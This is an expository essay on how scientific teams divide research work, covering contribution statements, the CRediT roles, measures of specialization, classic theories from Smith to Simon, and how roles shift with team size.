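# Division of labor and role specialization within scientific teams

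## What it means to divide research work within a team

Most scientific papers come from teams, whose members rarely all do the same things. One member may think up the study, two others run the experiments, another work out the statistics, and a professor write most of the text. The division of labor in a scientific team is how the activities of a research project are distributed among its members. For a long time, researchers studied it by observing or interviewing a small number of laboratories. Measuring it across thousands of papers became practical only after journals began to ask authors who did what.

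An author list shows little about how a team divided its work. In biology and medicine, the first author usually did the central work and the last is usually the senior supervisor, but the order cannot show which of the middle authors collected the data or ran the analysis, as Morton (2022) points out in *What author order can (and cannot) tell us*. Contribution statements provide this information in short notes in published papers that match authors to parts of the work. Journals introduced them in the late 1990s, according to Larivière, Pontille and Sugimoto (2021) in *Investigating the division of scientific labor using the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)*.

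### One statement as a table

In December 2006, seven researchers published *A Uniform Genomic Minor Histocompatibility Antigen Typing Methodology and Database* (Spierings, Drabbels and colleagues, 2006) in PLOS ONE. The paper presents a genetic test for minor histocompatibility antigens, small protein differences between a transplant donor and a recipient that can provoke an immune reaction even when the main tissue types match. Its contribution statement, reproduced in *Co-contributorship Network and Division of Labor in Individual Scientific Collaborations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), begins "Conceived and designed the experiments: EG ES JD" and continues with four more lines in the same form. The statement can be turned into a table by entering a 1 for each author named on a line and a 0 for everyone else.

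| Author | Conceived and designed | Performed experiments | Analyzed data | Contributed materials or tools | Wrote paper | Share of activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Spierings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Jos Drabbels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Matthijs Hendriks | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| Jos Pool | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Marijke Spruyt-Gerritse | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
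| Frans Claas | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Els Goulmy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| **Share of members** | 43% | 71% | 86% | 71% | 29% | 60% |

Spierings contributed to every task in the table, and Claas to only one. Six of the seven people analyzed data, but only two helped with the writing. The table also roughly separates conceptual work (choosing and framing the question, designing the study, interpreting the result) from technical work (running experiments, writing code, collecting and analyzing data). Hendriks, Pool and Spruyt-Gerritse did technical work and are not marked under design or writing. Interpretation has no separate column, so whoever interpreted the results is listed under analysis or writing.

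### Three measures

Haeussler and Sauermann's *The Division of Labor in Teams* (2016) defines three measures based on tables like this one. Suppose a team has N members and its project has K activities, and let a(i,j) be 1 if member i performs activity j and 0 otherwise.

G(i), the sum of row i divided by K, is the share of activities that member i performs. Haeussler and Sauermann classified authors as specialists if their share was 20% or less and as generalists if it was above 60%. By these cut-offs, Claas is a specialist, Spierings and Drabbels are generalists, and the other four are in between.

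D(j) is the share of team members who perform activity j, which is the sum of column j divided by N. An activity with a low D is concentrated, like writing in the transplant paper, and one with a high D is distributed, like the analysis.

To show how the measures behave, Haeussler and Sauermann made up two teams, each with five members and four activities.

| Member | Activities in Team A | Share | Activities in Team B | Share |
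|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 1, 2, 4 | 75% |
| 2 | 2 | 25% | 1, 2, 4 | 75% |
| 3 | 4 | 25% | 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 25% | 1, 2, 4 | 75% |
| 5 | 2, 3 | 50% | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% |
| **Average** | | **30%** | | **70%** |

Team A divides its labor more, because a lower average share means more division. The average can also be calculated by activity. One, two, one and two members of Team A perform activities 1 to 4, respectively, so the shares are 20%, 40%, 20% and 40%, and the average is again 30%. In Team B the shares are 80%, 80%, 40% and 80%, and the average is 70%.

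The row and column averages match for any team because both equal the sum of every a(i,j) divided by N × K. In the example, each team has 5 × 4 = 20 cells, of which Team A fills 6 and Team B 14, so both averages are 6/20 for Team A and 14/20 for Team B. A team whose members specialize more must therefore also have more concentrated activities on average, and a single number measures both.

The transplant team's 60% doesn't show how evenly its members divided the work. It would be the same if all seven had done three activities each, with no one like Spierings or Claas. The average also depends on whether it is taken over teams or over people. In the 12,995 PLOS ONE papers that Haeussler and Sauermann analyzed, the average team had a share of 56%, while the average author performed 51% of the activities on their paper. The second figure is lower because large teams contribute more authors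 to it, and their members tend to do a smaller share each. About 21% of the authors were specialists and almost 30% were generalists.

The third measure is the correlation between two activities across the members of a team. It is positive when the people who do one also tend to do the other. In Team B, exactly the same members perform activities 1 and 2, so the correlation is 1.00. Activities 1 and 3 are mostly done by different people, and their correlation is −0.61. The average over all pairs of activities is −0.25 for Team A and 0.19 for Team B.

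The correlations between specific pairs of activities are more informative than their average. For example, four people could conceive, run, analyze and write up a study with two people on each activity and two activities per person. In one plan, two people conceive and run the study, and the other two analyze it and write it up. In another, one person conceives and runs, the next runs and analyzes, the third analyzes and writes, and the fourth writes and conceives. Every G and every D is 50% under both plans, and the average correlation is also the same, −1/3. But only the second plan has someone who both runs the experiments and analyzes them, which matters for working out where the project needs explaining and handing over.

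In real papers, people who do one research activity are sometimes much more likely to do another. Haeussler and Sauermann compared coauthors on the same paper, holding constant their other activities and their publication record. Those who had conceived the study were about 41 percentage points more likely to have written the paper than those who had not. Supplying materials was negatively associated with every other activity, most strongly with performing experiments. The transplant paper is an exception, since the same five people supplied materials and performed the experiments. It is less clear why some activities go together. They may depend on each other so closely that dividing them would be inconvenient, or they may draw on the same knowledge.

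Another weakness of a raw correlation is that generalists produce overlaps just by doing a lot. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) accounts for this by randomly reassigning the roles within each paper, keeping the number of roles per author and the number of authors per role fixed, and then comparing the real pairings with the random ones. Ten different tables have Team B's row and column totals. Across those ten, an average of 3.4 members perform both activity 1 and activity 2, compared with 4 in the actual team, so the totals alone produce most of the overlap. They do not produce most of the correlation, which averages 0.25 across the ten tables, compared with 1.00 in the actual team.

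"Specialist" has a second meaning in this literature. Lu and colleagues use it for an author who performs all of their tasks alone, and call an author who shares every task a team-player. By their definition Claas is a team-player, because five others also analyzed data. The transplant paper has seven team-players and no specialists. Counts of specialists from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

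### From five categories to 14 roles

These numbers depend on the contribution categories, which PLOS changed in 2016. After its launch in 2006, PLOS ONE used a form with the same five categories as the transplant paper: conceiving and designing the study, performing the experiments, contributing materials or analysis tools, analyzing the data, and writing the paper. The form also had a free-text field for other contributions, such as "found the grant", but only 18% of the papers in Haeussler and Sauermann's sample used it.

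The replacement was CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, a standard list of 14 roles. It grew out of a 2012 workshop and a pilot project among publishers, funders and researchers. *CRediT where Credit is due* (Kerridge, 2019) traces its origin to a *Nature* article of 17 April 2014, while Larivière and colleagues date the finished taxonomy to 2015. PLOS has required it since June 2016. The corresponding author assigns the roles, and every author must have at least one. CRediT became an American National Standard on 14 January 2022, and NISO's *CRediT, Contributor Roles Taxonomy* (2022) gives the definitions. The table below shortens them and adds the nearest old category, though the match is sometimes loose.

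| CRediT role | What it covers | Nearest older PLOS category |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Ideas; forming or changing the research goals | Conceived and designed |
| Methodology | Designing the method; creating models | Conceived and designed |
| Investigation | Performing experiments or collecting data | Performed experiments |
| Resources | Supplying samples, patients, instruments or computing | Contributed materials or tools |
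| Software | Writing and testing code | Contributed materials or tools |
| Data curation | Annotating, cleaning and keeping data for reuse | Analyzed data |
| Formal analysis | Applying statistics, mathematics or computation to the data | Analyzed data |
| Visualization | Preparing figures and other displays of data | Analyzed data |
| Validation | Checking that results replicate | None |
| Writing – original draft | Writing the first draft | Wrote paper |
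| Writing – review & editing | Commenting on the draft and revising it | Wrote paper |
| Supervision | Overseeing and leading the research; mentoring | None |
| Project administration | Managing and coordinating the work | None |
| Funding acquisition | Getting the money | None |

The new list records some work that used to be classed as "other" or left out, especially supervision, management and fundraising. It also changes who counts as a specialist. Someone who cleans the data, runs the statistics and draws the figures might have ticked one of five categories on the old form, or 20%, and counted as a specialist. On a paper that lists all 14 CRediT roles, the same work covers three roles, or 21%, which just misses the cut-off. Not every paper lists all 14, however. In Kerridge's preliminary figures for 15,566 PLOS papers from 2017 and 2018, the average paper reported 10.9 roles, and only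 about 40% of papers reported software.

Comparing papers from before and after 2016 therefore requires a common set of categories, and even studies that use only CRediT often merge its roles. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026), which covers 117,211 PLOS ONE papers, groups the 14 CRediT roles into six task domains. Merging loses detail but makes the activities easier to tell apart. Haeussler and Sauermann make the related point that teams can be compared only if the level of detail stays fixed.

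CRediT's roles suit some fields better than others. Solen, Willett and McNutt (2026), in *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research*, asked 21 researchers in visualization and human-computer interaction to describe the work on a recent paper twice, first in their own words and then with CRediT. Several found the "Visualization" role confusing, since visualization is the whole subject of their field. Others saw no obvious role for designing a prototype, recruiting participants or applying for ethics approval, and filed design work under software or resources. The sample was small and began with one author's collaborators, so the study can't establish how common these problems are, but it does show that a blank in the table can mean that the form had no place for the work.

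Even if the statements are accurate, the table doesn't show how much work each person did, because an afternoon of analysis and a year of it are both recorded as a 1. Haeussler and Sauermann extend their framework to shares of effort, but the PLOS form does not collect them. Some newer formats do record degrees of contribution. One that Solen and colleagues tried on their own paper marks each person as lead, supporter or neither for each kind of work.

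### Dividing by activity and dividing by field

People often call a scientist a specialist because she knows a great deal about one subject, such as virology. That is specialization by field, whereas the measures above concern specialization by activity. A virologist who designs, runs, analyzes and writes up her part of a project is a specialist by field and a generalist by activity. A statistician who only does analysis, for virologists one month and ecologists the next, is the reverse. The same kind of table can describe either type of specialization, with activities or fields in the columns.

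Haeussler and Sauermann found some evidence that interdisciplinary teams divide their work less by activity. They compared teams of the same size, using the number of fields listed on a paper as a rough measure of how interdisciplinary it was. Papers with more fields had less division of labor, mainly because larger shares of the team took part in experiments and analysis. Haeussler and Sauermann suggest that each discipline brings its own empirical techniques, so the team cannot leave all the technical work to one or two people. That seems plausible, but the fields are listed for the paper as a whole, so they don't show what any one author knows.

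Dividing work by activity is a practical question in AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Much of the daily work is technical, such as training models, running experiments on them and writing the code that scores the results. It is unclear how much of this work a research lead, who chooses a project and decides what to do next, can hand over as tasks whose goal, inputs and test of success are specified in advance. If most of the important choices arise only during the work, a junior researcher who can run every experiment will still need someone senior close by, and senior people's time will limit how many projects the field can pursue.

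## Why dividing research saves effort, and what limits it

The theory of the division of labor began with factories. Adam Smith (1776), in *Of the Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, described a workshop where ten men made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. The work was divided into about eighteen operations, with one man drawing out the wire, another straightening it, and another cutting it. Smith estimated that an untrained man working alone could not have made 20 pins in a day, and perhaps not one. By that estimate, dividing the work multiplied output per person at least 240 times.

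### Where the savings come from

Adam Smith attributed the gains from dividing labor to practice, the time workers save by not switching between jobs, and the machines that people tend to invent when they do one thing all day. To illustrate practice, he wrote that a blacksmith who made nails among other things could seldom make more than 1,000 a day, while boys who had never done any other work made over 2,300. Similarly, a laboratory technician who slices tissue every day works faster and ruins fewer samples than a professor who does it twice a year, and someone who cleans the same kind of data every week has a good reason to write a script for it.

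Smith believed that science gained in the same way, because each thinker becomes more expert in his own branch. But that is specialization by field, and he did not say how the members of a single project should divide its work. He also noticed that farm work is hard to divide. The same man often plowed, sowed and reaped, because each job comes up in a different season and none could keep one person busy all year. Similarly, if a small research project needs a statistician for three weeks a year, a specialist only makes sense if she works on many projects.

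The mathematician Charles Babbage thought that practice mattered less in the long run, because after three or four years a workman with several jobs is not far behind one who has only ever had one (*On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, 1832). But every apprentice spends time and spoils material on each process he learns, so a workshop saves both by having fewer people learn each one. Haeussler and Sauermann apply the same reasoning to research, where the fixed costs include instruments and stocks of knowledge. Suppose a microscopy method takes 200 hours to learn and a project needs 400 hours of it. One person can do it all in 600 hours. Four people sharing the work would spend 800 hours learning and 400 working, or 1,200 in total, but they would finish in half the time, which might be worthwhile before a deadline.

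Babbage added that dividing the work saves on wages, because a manufacturer can then buy exactly as much skill as each step needs. If one person does everything, that person must be skilled enough for the hardest step, and the manufacturer pays for that skill all day. In English pin-making, ten people spent a total of about 7.7 hours on a pound of pins, and their labor cost about 13 pence. The man who coated the pins with tin earned 6 shillings a day, while the women who put on the heads, which took more than half of the total time, earned 1 shilling and 3 pence. If the tinner had done every step himself, as quickly as the others did, the labor would have cost 46 pence, or about 3.6 times as much. (Babbage wrote 3¾, which doesn't quite match his figures.) Dividing the work saves this money even if nobody gets faster. In a laboratory, the most expensive time is usually that of a few senior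 people.

Babbage also gave an example from science. In the 1790s, the French government wanted an enormous set of mathematical tables to go with the new decimal system, and put the engineer Gaspard de Prony in charge. Prony realized that he would not live long enough to finish them, even with three or four able colleagues. Then he happened to open Smith's book at the chapter on pins, and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. Five or six eminent mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people who knew mathematics well turned the formulas into numbers, gave out the calculations and checked the results. Another 60 to 80 people only added and subtracted. Nine-tenths of them knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

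The method of differences made this possible. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and those differences always grow by 2. Anyone who can add can therefore find the next square by computing 9 + 2 = 11 and then 25 + 11 = 36. Checking also took little work, because two workshops computed the same tables separately and the middle group could verify results without redoing them all. Babbage concluded that dividing labor saves skill in mental work as it does in mechanical work. But the project still needed some of the best mathematicians in France to reduce the calculations to such simple steps.

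### How coordination cost limits a team

Smith thought that the size of the market was the main limit on dividing labor. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, Becker and Murphy (1994, first published in 1992) argue that coordination cost, the time and effort of fitting different people's work together, usually limits it sooner. Although pins were cheap to ship, England's pin factories didn't merge and divide the work further, possibly because merging would have cost more than it saved.

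In Becker and Murphy's model, a product requires a continuous range of tasks, and the task with the lowest output holds back the whole. Each of n identical team members takes 1/n of the tasks, and therefore has n times as long for each task as someone working alone. Part of that time goes into learning the task and the rest into doing it. The extra time lets the member do more and also do it better, so the output of each task grows as n^(1 + θ), where θ measures how much learning time raises productivity. Dividing by n people gives an output per person of P × n^θ, where P combines technology and general knowledge. If coordination were free, this would keep rising, and the best team would include everyone available. Becker and Murphy subtract a coordination cost per person, λ × n^β, which leaves

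y = P × n^θ − λ × n^β.

The team should grow until one more member would raise the cost by as much as the benefit. As long as β is larger than θ, that happens at

n* = (θP / βλ)^(1/(β − θ)).

As a made-up example, let P = 10, θ = ½, λ = 1 and β = 1. The benefit per person is then 10√n and the cost is n, roughly as expected if every member had to keep up with every other. An extra member adds about 5/√n to the benefit and 1 to the cost. These are equal at n = 25, which is the best team size. If the cost doubles to 2n, the best size falls to 6.25.

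| Team size | Benefit per person (10√n) | Net benefit if the cost is n | Net benefit if the cost is 2n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 6 | 24.5 | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| 16 | 40 | 24 | 8 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 36 | 60 | 24 | −12 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | −100 |

If coordination takes twice as much effort, the best team size falls to a quarter of what it was, and a team that stayed at 25 would lose its entire net benefit. Small errors in team size matter much less, since at the original level of effort, teams of 16 and 36 both come within 4% of the maximum net benefit per person. At that level, a funder with 100 researchers would get 2,500 units of net benefit from four teams of 25 and none from a single team of 100.

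Becker and Murphy include incentive problems in coordination costs, along with meetings and misunderstandings. People have less reason to work hard when they get a smaller share of the reward, and anyone whose piece is essential can hold up the others. In their example from scholarship, a historian who specialized in a period of only a few years would know it very well but would constantly need to consult specialists in the years before and after. Historians reduce this need by choosing longer and more self-contained periods.

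The model also predicts that specialization increases with knowledge. If P rises from 10 to 20 in the example, the best team size grows from 25 to 100. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why at most about 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with more than 75% in the United States by the time they wrote. The economist Benjamin Jones calls a related explanation the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Researchers can study longer or master a narrower area, and those with narrower expertise need more collaborators. That would explain both longer doctorates and the growth of scientific collaboration.

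The two theories agree about teams but differ about progress. Becker and Murphy think specialization helps people absorb more knowledge, which makes further growth easier. Jones expects growth to slow because researchers have more to learn. *Against the burden of knowledge* objects that discoveries often replace old knowledge, as when astronomers adopted elliptical orbits and dropped Ptolemaic epicycles. This clearly happens with theories, but methods seem more likely to accumulate. A biologist who takes up gene sequencing still has to understand statistics. Jones's argument requires only that new knowledge arrives faster than old knowledge becomes useless.

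### Work that is hard to hand over

Becker and Murphy assume, for simplicity, that every task depends equally on the others. Research tasks vary greatly in how much they depend on one another. The organizational theorist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence.

Under pooled interdependence, people work separately and someone combines the results at the end. For example, six hospitals collecting blood samples under the same written protocol need to agree on the protocol beforehand, but have little reason to talk during collection. Under sequential interdependence, one person's output is the next person's input, as when a sequencing facility sends its data to an analyst. Coordination then mostly means scheduling and a clean handover. Under reciprocal interdependence, work goes back and forth. A chemist designing a fluorescent dye and a biologist testing it in cells may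 each have to adjust to the other's work after every trial. Haeussler and Sauermann add the case of activities that people must perform at the same time, such as two researchers operating on one animal.

In the model's terms, λ is low for the hospitals and high for the chemist and the biologist. The hospital project might work well with 25 people, while the chemistry and biology project might work better with six, or even with one person who knows both fields. Becker and Murphy describe a similar solution in law and economics, where some people take degrees in both subjects to avoid having to coordinate with someone from the other field.

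Dividing research takes more effort when people must exchange results often, and also when they can't put what they know into words. Codified knowledge is written down well enough for others to use, as in a protocol, a data file or code. Tacit knowledge is what people can use without being able to state it. Most swimmers, for example, don't know that they stay afloat partly by never completely emptying their lungs. In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, von Hippel (1994) quotes a scientist on the difficulty of copying a gravity-wave detector. The crucial detail might be something nobody would think to put in a methods section, such as how the builder glued on the sensors, or that the technician weighed them down with a copy of *Physical Review*.

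Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, calls information "sticky" when it is expensive to move to another place in a form that people there can use. He cites a study of 26 international technology transfers in which moving the know-how took between 2% and 59% of project costs, and 19% on average. Those were industrial projects in which both sides cooperated, so the percentages may not apply to laboratories. In another of his examples, which is closer to research, engineers diagnosing 27 failures in machines that assembled circuit boards moved between the factory and their own laboratory about twice per problem, and up to seven times in some cases. No single fact was very expensive to send, but the engineers couldn't tell which facts they needed until they had tried something.

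Work that relies on tacit skill can still be divided when the result is easy to pass on, even if the skill is not. An artist can order green paint in an exact shade without explaining the painting, and the manufacturer can supply it without explaining the chemistry. Likewise, an analyst who can't operate a microscope can use a microscopist's images, provided that the images contain everything the analysis needs. Anything that makes it easier to explain and hand over work should allow more division, which is one reason to expect language models to make tasks easier to separate.

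### Where to cut a project

A team can also reduce how much coordination it needs by dividing the same work differently. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, calls a system nearly decomposable when the links inside its parts are much stronger than the links between them. He imagines a well-insulated building whose rooms have thick walls and contain cubicles with thin partitions. The cubicles in each room reach about the same temperature within a few hours, while the rooms take a few days to even out. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and one thermometer per room is enough to track how the rooms affect each other over the longer run. A research project with this structure could leave its subgroups alone for weeks and then have them exchange short summaries. In a project without this structure, everyone would need to know the details of everyone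 else's work.

Simon also tells a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who each build watches of 1,000 parts. Whenever the phone interrupts Tempus, he has to start the watch again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, so he loses only the one he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption with each part, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch, though the ratio is nearer 2,000 if every part that each man fits is counted. Research projects are interrupted too, when a student graduates or an experiment fails. A cleaned and documented dataset survives either interruption much better than a half-finished analysis that only one person understands.

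Dividing a search effectively also requires some way to recognize partial success. Simon's example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Trying combinations blindly would take 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right setting, it takes about 500, and ten people could take one dial each and finish after about 50 attempts apiece. Without the clicks, nobody could tell whether their dial was right. The ten could at best divide up the complete combinations, leaving each person about 5 billion billion attempts. A research task is similarly easier to delegate if the person doing it can tell when it has succeeded, for example when a simulation reproduces a known result.

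von Hippel (1990), in *Task Partitioning*, turns these ideas into advice about where to put the boundaries. A complete task specification gives the nature of the task, the inputs it will receive, and the outputs it must deliver, where and when. He defines the interdependence between two tasks as the probability that doing one of them to specification will require related problem-solving in the other. Suppose two firms are designing an airplane. If one takes the body and the other the engine, they can do much of the detailed work separately. If one takes the front half of everything and the other the back half, they will constantly disrupt each other's work, because changing the shape of the nose affects the tail. Both arrangements have two firms and produce one airplane, but engineers would probably refuse to try the second.

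The best place to divide the work also depends on how much the workers still have to figure out. Two interior decorators could each design half a room for a hotel chain with a strict formula, but this would make little sense for most rooms. In familiar kinds of projects, experienced people can often predict where problems will arise and which other tasks will have to change. An engine designer knows that a new piston top will probably require a new cavity in the cylinder head but no change to the alternator. Such predictions are much harder in very novel projects, including much of research. Von Hippel suggests dividing these projects as they unfold, assigning each task once it becomes clear what it is. Someone still has to follow the whole project closely enough to notice when that happens.

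### Which research activities should split easily

Together, the theories predict whether a person can do an activity without doing the rest of the project, and whether many people can share that activity. For instance, a difficult instrument may suit a dedicated operator, but training ten would be wasteful.

| Activity | Can someone do only this? | Can many people share it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
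| Supplying samples or materials | Yes | Usually | Others can use the material without the supplier's skill |
| Collecting data under a fixed protocol | Yes | Yes | The team can pool the results at the end |
| Running a difficult instrument | Yes | Rarely | Training is costly, but the output is a data file |
| Standard statistical analysis | Often | Sometimes | The methods are codified, but odd results lead back to the experiment |
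| Choosing the question and designing the study | Rarely | Rarely | Each choice affects the other tasks, and early results can change it |
| Interpreting the results and writing the paper | Rarely | Partly | The argument draws on both the design and the findings |

Haeussler and Sauermann's contribution data from PLOS ONE broadly fit the table. Specialists were most common among authors who performed experiments or supplied materials, less common among those who did the analysis, and least common among those who conceived the study or wrote the paper, who also included the most generalists. This supports the theory only weakly, because senior scientists may just keep the work they prefer and delegate the rest.

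On average, 63% of a paper's authors took part in data analysis, more than in any other activity, even though analysis often takes special training that might be expected to limit it to a few people. Authors who analyzed data were also more likely than their coauthors to have performed the experiments and to have written the paper. Haeussler and Sauermann suggest that analysis and experiments are reciprocally interdependent, which would make sense if strange results lead people to run more experiments. The form may exaggerate how widely analysis is shared, though, since fitting a complicated model and discussing a graph could both count as analysis.

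The predictions should also change during a project. While a team is still working out a protocol, data collection is reciprocal, because each trial can change the instructions. Once the protocol is stable, data collection becomes pooled, and dozens of people can share it. The same should hold for an alignment experiment once the researchers have settled how to score a model's answers. Conceptual work should therefore stay with a few people who also take part in the early trials, and most of the division should come later. According to von Hippel, if a team divides the work too early and the specification then changes, the finished work may be worthless, and people who try to save it may settle for a worse solution.

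## How the split changes as teams grow

Researchers can use contribution statements to compare papers with few authors to papers with many, and check whether conceptual work stays with a few people while technical work is spread among more. But this compares different projects rather than one team as it grows. A project that needs a lot of data may take on more people for that reason, so the work can determine the size of the team as well as the reverse.

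### From two authors to twenty

Haeussler and Sauermann started with 14,602 articles that PLOS ONE published between February 2007 and September 2011. They removed papers with one author, incomplete contribution statements, or authors they couldn't find in a database of earlier publications. They also removed 150 papers with more than 20 authors, partly because very large projects may work differently. The remaining 12,995 papers had 83,727 authors, or 6.4 per paper, and 87% of the teams had ten members or fewer.

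In teams of two, the average member performed about 3.5 activities, or 80% of those on the paper's list. In teams of 14 or more, the average member performed about two, or 43%.

Part of this fall is arithmetic. Every activity needs at least one person, so two people with five activities must fill at least five of the ten cells in their table, and their average share can't be lower than 50%. In a team of 14, everyone could do a single activity, for an average of 20%. Lu and colleagues use a measure that corrects for this, called normalized density:

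(k − m) / (N × K − m)

As before, N is the number of members and K the number of activities. If k is the number of filled cells and m is the larger of N and K, which is the fewest cells a team can fill, the measure is (k − m)/(NK − m). It is 0 when a team divides its work as much as possible and 1 when everyone does everything. With five activities, Haeussler and Sauermann's average for pairs corresponds to 8 of 10 filled cells, which gives (8 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.60. Their average for large teams corresponds to a team of 14 filling about 30 of 70 cells, which gives (30 − 14)/(70 − 14) = 0.29. Larger teams therefore divide their work more, even after this correction.

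The change is much greater for some activities than for others. Converting the shares to numbers of people makes this clearer.

| Activity | Share in teams of 2 | People | Share in teams of 20 | People | Increase in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the paper | 90% | 1.8 | 32% | 6.4 | 3.6 times |
| Performed experiments | 63% | 1.3 | 51% | 10.2 | 8.1 times |

In two-person teams, both authors usually write, but only one runs the experiments. Judging from the averages, both wrote in about 80% of pairs, and both ran experiments in only about 26%. In a team of 20, about ten people run experiments and six write, so of the 18 additional members, about half run experiments and a quarter write.

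As teams grow, the share of members who conceive the study falls about as much as the share who write, and the share who analyze data falls less. Haeussler and Sauermann estimated the effect of team size while holding constant the paper's fields, length and funding, the first author's country, and the number of institutions involved. Their estimates imply that adding a third member to a team of two lowers the share who write by about 9 percentage points, the share who conceive the study by 8, the share who analyze data by 5, and the share who run experiments by less than 1.

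Among teams of the same size, each additional institution was associated with a drop of about 2 percentage points in the share of members who ran experiments and a rise of 1.5 points in the share who wrote. This may be because experiments take place at one or two sites, while every institution wants someone involved in the writing.

Haeussler and Sauermann define specialists as team members who perform 20% or less of the activities listed in a paper. The share of specialists rises with team size until teams reach about 15 members, then levels off at around 30%. The cut-off exaggerates this rise a little because small teams list fewer activities than large ones (about 4.5 compared with 5), and someone who performs one of only four listed activities has done 25% of them, too much to count as a specialist. But the rise remained when Haeussler and Sauermann held the number of listed activities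 constant.

Large teams also keep some generalists, who perform more than 60% of the activities. Their share of the team falls until teams have about ten members and then stays near 18%, or about two people in a team of ten and between three and four in a team of 20. Haeussler and Sauermann suggest that these people help fit everyone else's work together. At least one of them may just be the person whose project it is. Larivière, Desrochers and colleagues found in *Contributorship and division of labor in knowledge production* (2016) that first authors took part in more than 82% of the tasks on average in every discipline. Most large teams would still have one or two other generalists, and coordination seems a reasonable explanation for them.

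### Why conceptual work spreads slowly

Haeussler and Sauermann propose two explanations for the slower growth in the number of people who conceive and write. Conceptual work may be a roughly fixed amount, since a study needs one design and one paper whether it has 50 samples or 5,000. Or it may be hard to divide among many people. If the amount is fixed, two people can do the conceptual work for a team of twenty without falling behind. If it grows with the project and only a few people can share it, they will eventually delay everyone else, and recruiting more people to run experiments won't help.

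Paper length is a rough test of whether teams add writers when there is more to write. In Haeussler and Sauermann's regressions, which compare teams of the same size, ten extra pages went with a share of writers about 2 percentage points lower. The share who ran experiments was about 5 points higher, and the share who analyzed data about 6 points higher. Bigger projects thus seem to draw more people into the technical work but not the writing, which fits the idea that writing is hard to split. I would not put much weight on this, though, because the extra pages may contain figures and methods that take little conceptual work.

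Under either explanation, it is odd that a team of 20 has more than six writers. The reason may be that "wrote the paper" on the old PLOS form could cover both drafting it and commenting on someone else's draft, which CRediT lists as separate roles. In *How do data authors perform in data-intensive research activities?* (2025), Yang, Yu and Liu analyzed 1,513 papers from 2022 and 2023 in *Data in Brief*, a journal that publishes descriptions of datasets. They built on a 2021 study by Larivière and colleagues, which examined how CRediT's 14 roles vary with the number of authors in 30,054 PLOS papers.

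Yang and colleagues found that half or more of the authors in small teams worked on conceptualization, methodology and the original draft, but only about a fifth did in teams of more than ten. Half of four people is two and a fifth of twelve is 2.4, so the number of people hardly changes. Between a third and a half of authors reviewed and edited the text in teams of every size, which would be four to six people in a team of twelve. Many of the six writers on a 20-author PLOS paper may therefore have commented on a draft that one or two others wrote. Commenting is easy to share because people can do it separately.

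The same pattern appears across fields. Multiplying the percentage of authors in each role by the average number of authors gives the number of people who do each kind of work on a typical data paper. The table shows eight of the 13 fields that Yang and colleagues compared.

| Field | Authors per paper | Conceptualization | Original draft | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and management | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
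| Social sciences | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Computer science | 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Engineering | 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Chemistry | 5.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Biological sciences | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Earth and planetary sciences | 6.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Health and medical sciences | 7.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Health papers have more than twice as many authors as business papers and over three times as many people collecting data or running experiments, but only about a third more people working on the idea. Across all 13 fields, the average number of people working on the idea ranges only from 1.7 to 2.4. Yang and colleagues conclude that teams grow mainly because they need people for practical work such as collecting and handling data.

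Data papers describe a dataset and don't have to argue for a conclusion. A fixed amount of conceptual work is quite plausible for them, but less so for a research article, where every new experiment can change the argument. The shares also fluctuate in teams of more than ten. Contribution statements can't show which explanation is right because they don't record hours, which would be a better test. If the amount of conceptual work is fixed, the people who do it should spend about as long on it in a large project as in a small one. If it grows but is hard to split, their hours should rise with the size of the project.

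### Who works alone

The measures so far count each person's activities. Lu and colleagues asked whether people share them, using 138,787 papers published in seven PLOS journals between 2006 and 2015. They call people who do all their tasks alone "specialists", those who share all their tasks "team-players", and those who do some alone and share others "versatiles". If Eric Spierings had written the transplant paper by himself, for example, he would have been a versatile, because he shared his other four tasks.

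With these definitions, the share of specialists falls rather than rises as teams grow, from about 15% of authors in the smallest teams to about 0.5% in large ones, while the share of team-players rises from around 45% to around 95%. This doesn't contradict Haeussler and Sauermann. In a team of 20, someone who only runs experiments is a specialist by their definition but a team-player by Lu and colleagues', because about nine other people also run experiments. Each member of a large team does fewer kinds of work, but is rarely the only one doing any of them.

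That makes real teams look less like Smith's pin factory. But the categories are broad. Two people who "performed the experiments" may have run different experiments in different cities, so a team-player in this sense may never have worked closely with anyone.

Lu and colleagues also compared real papers with two kinds of randomized papers. For the simpler kind, they kept the total number of links between authors and tasks but assigned the links at random, making sure that every author had a task and every task had an author. Real papers had more versatiles than these randomized papers. Large teams also still had specialists, whom random assignment would almost eliminate. Some tasks therefore seem to stay with one person even when many others are available.

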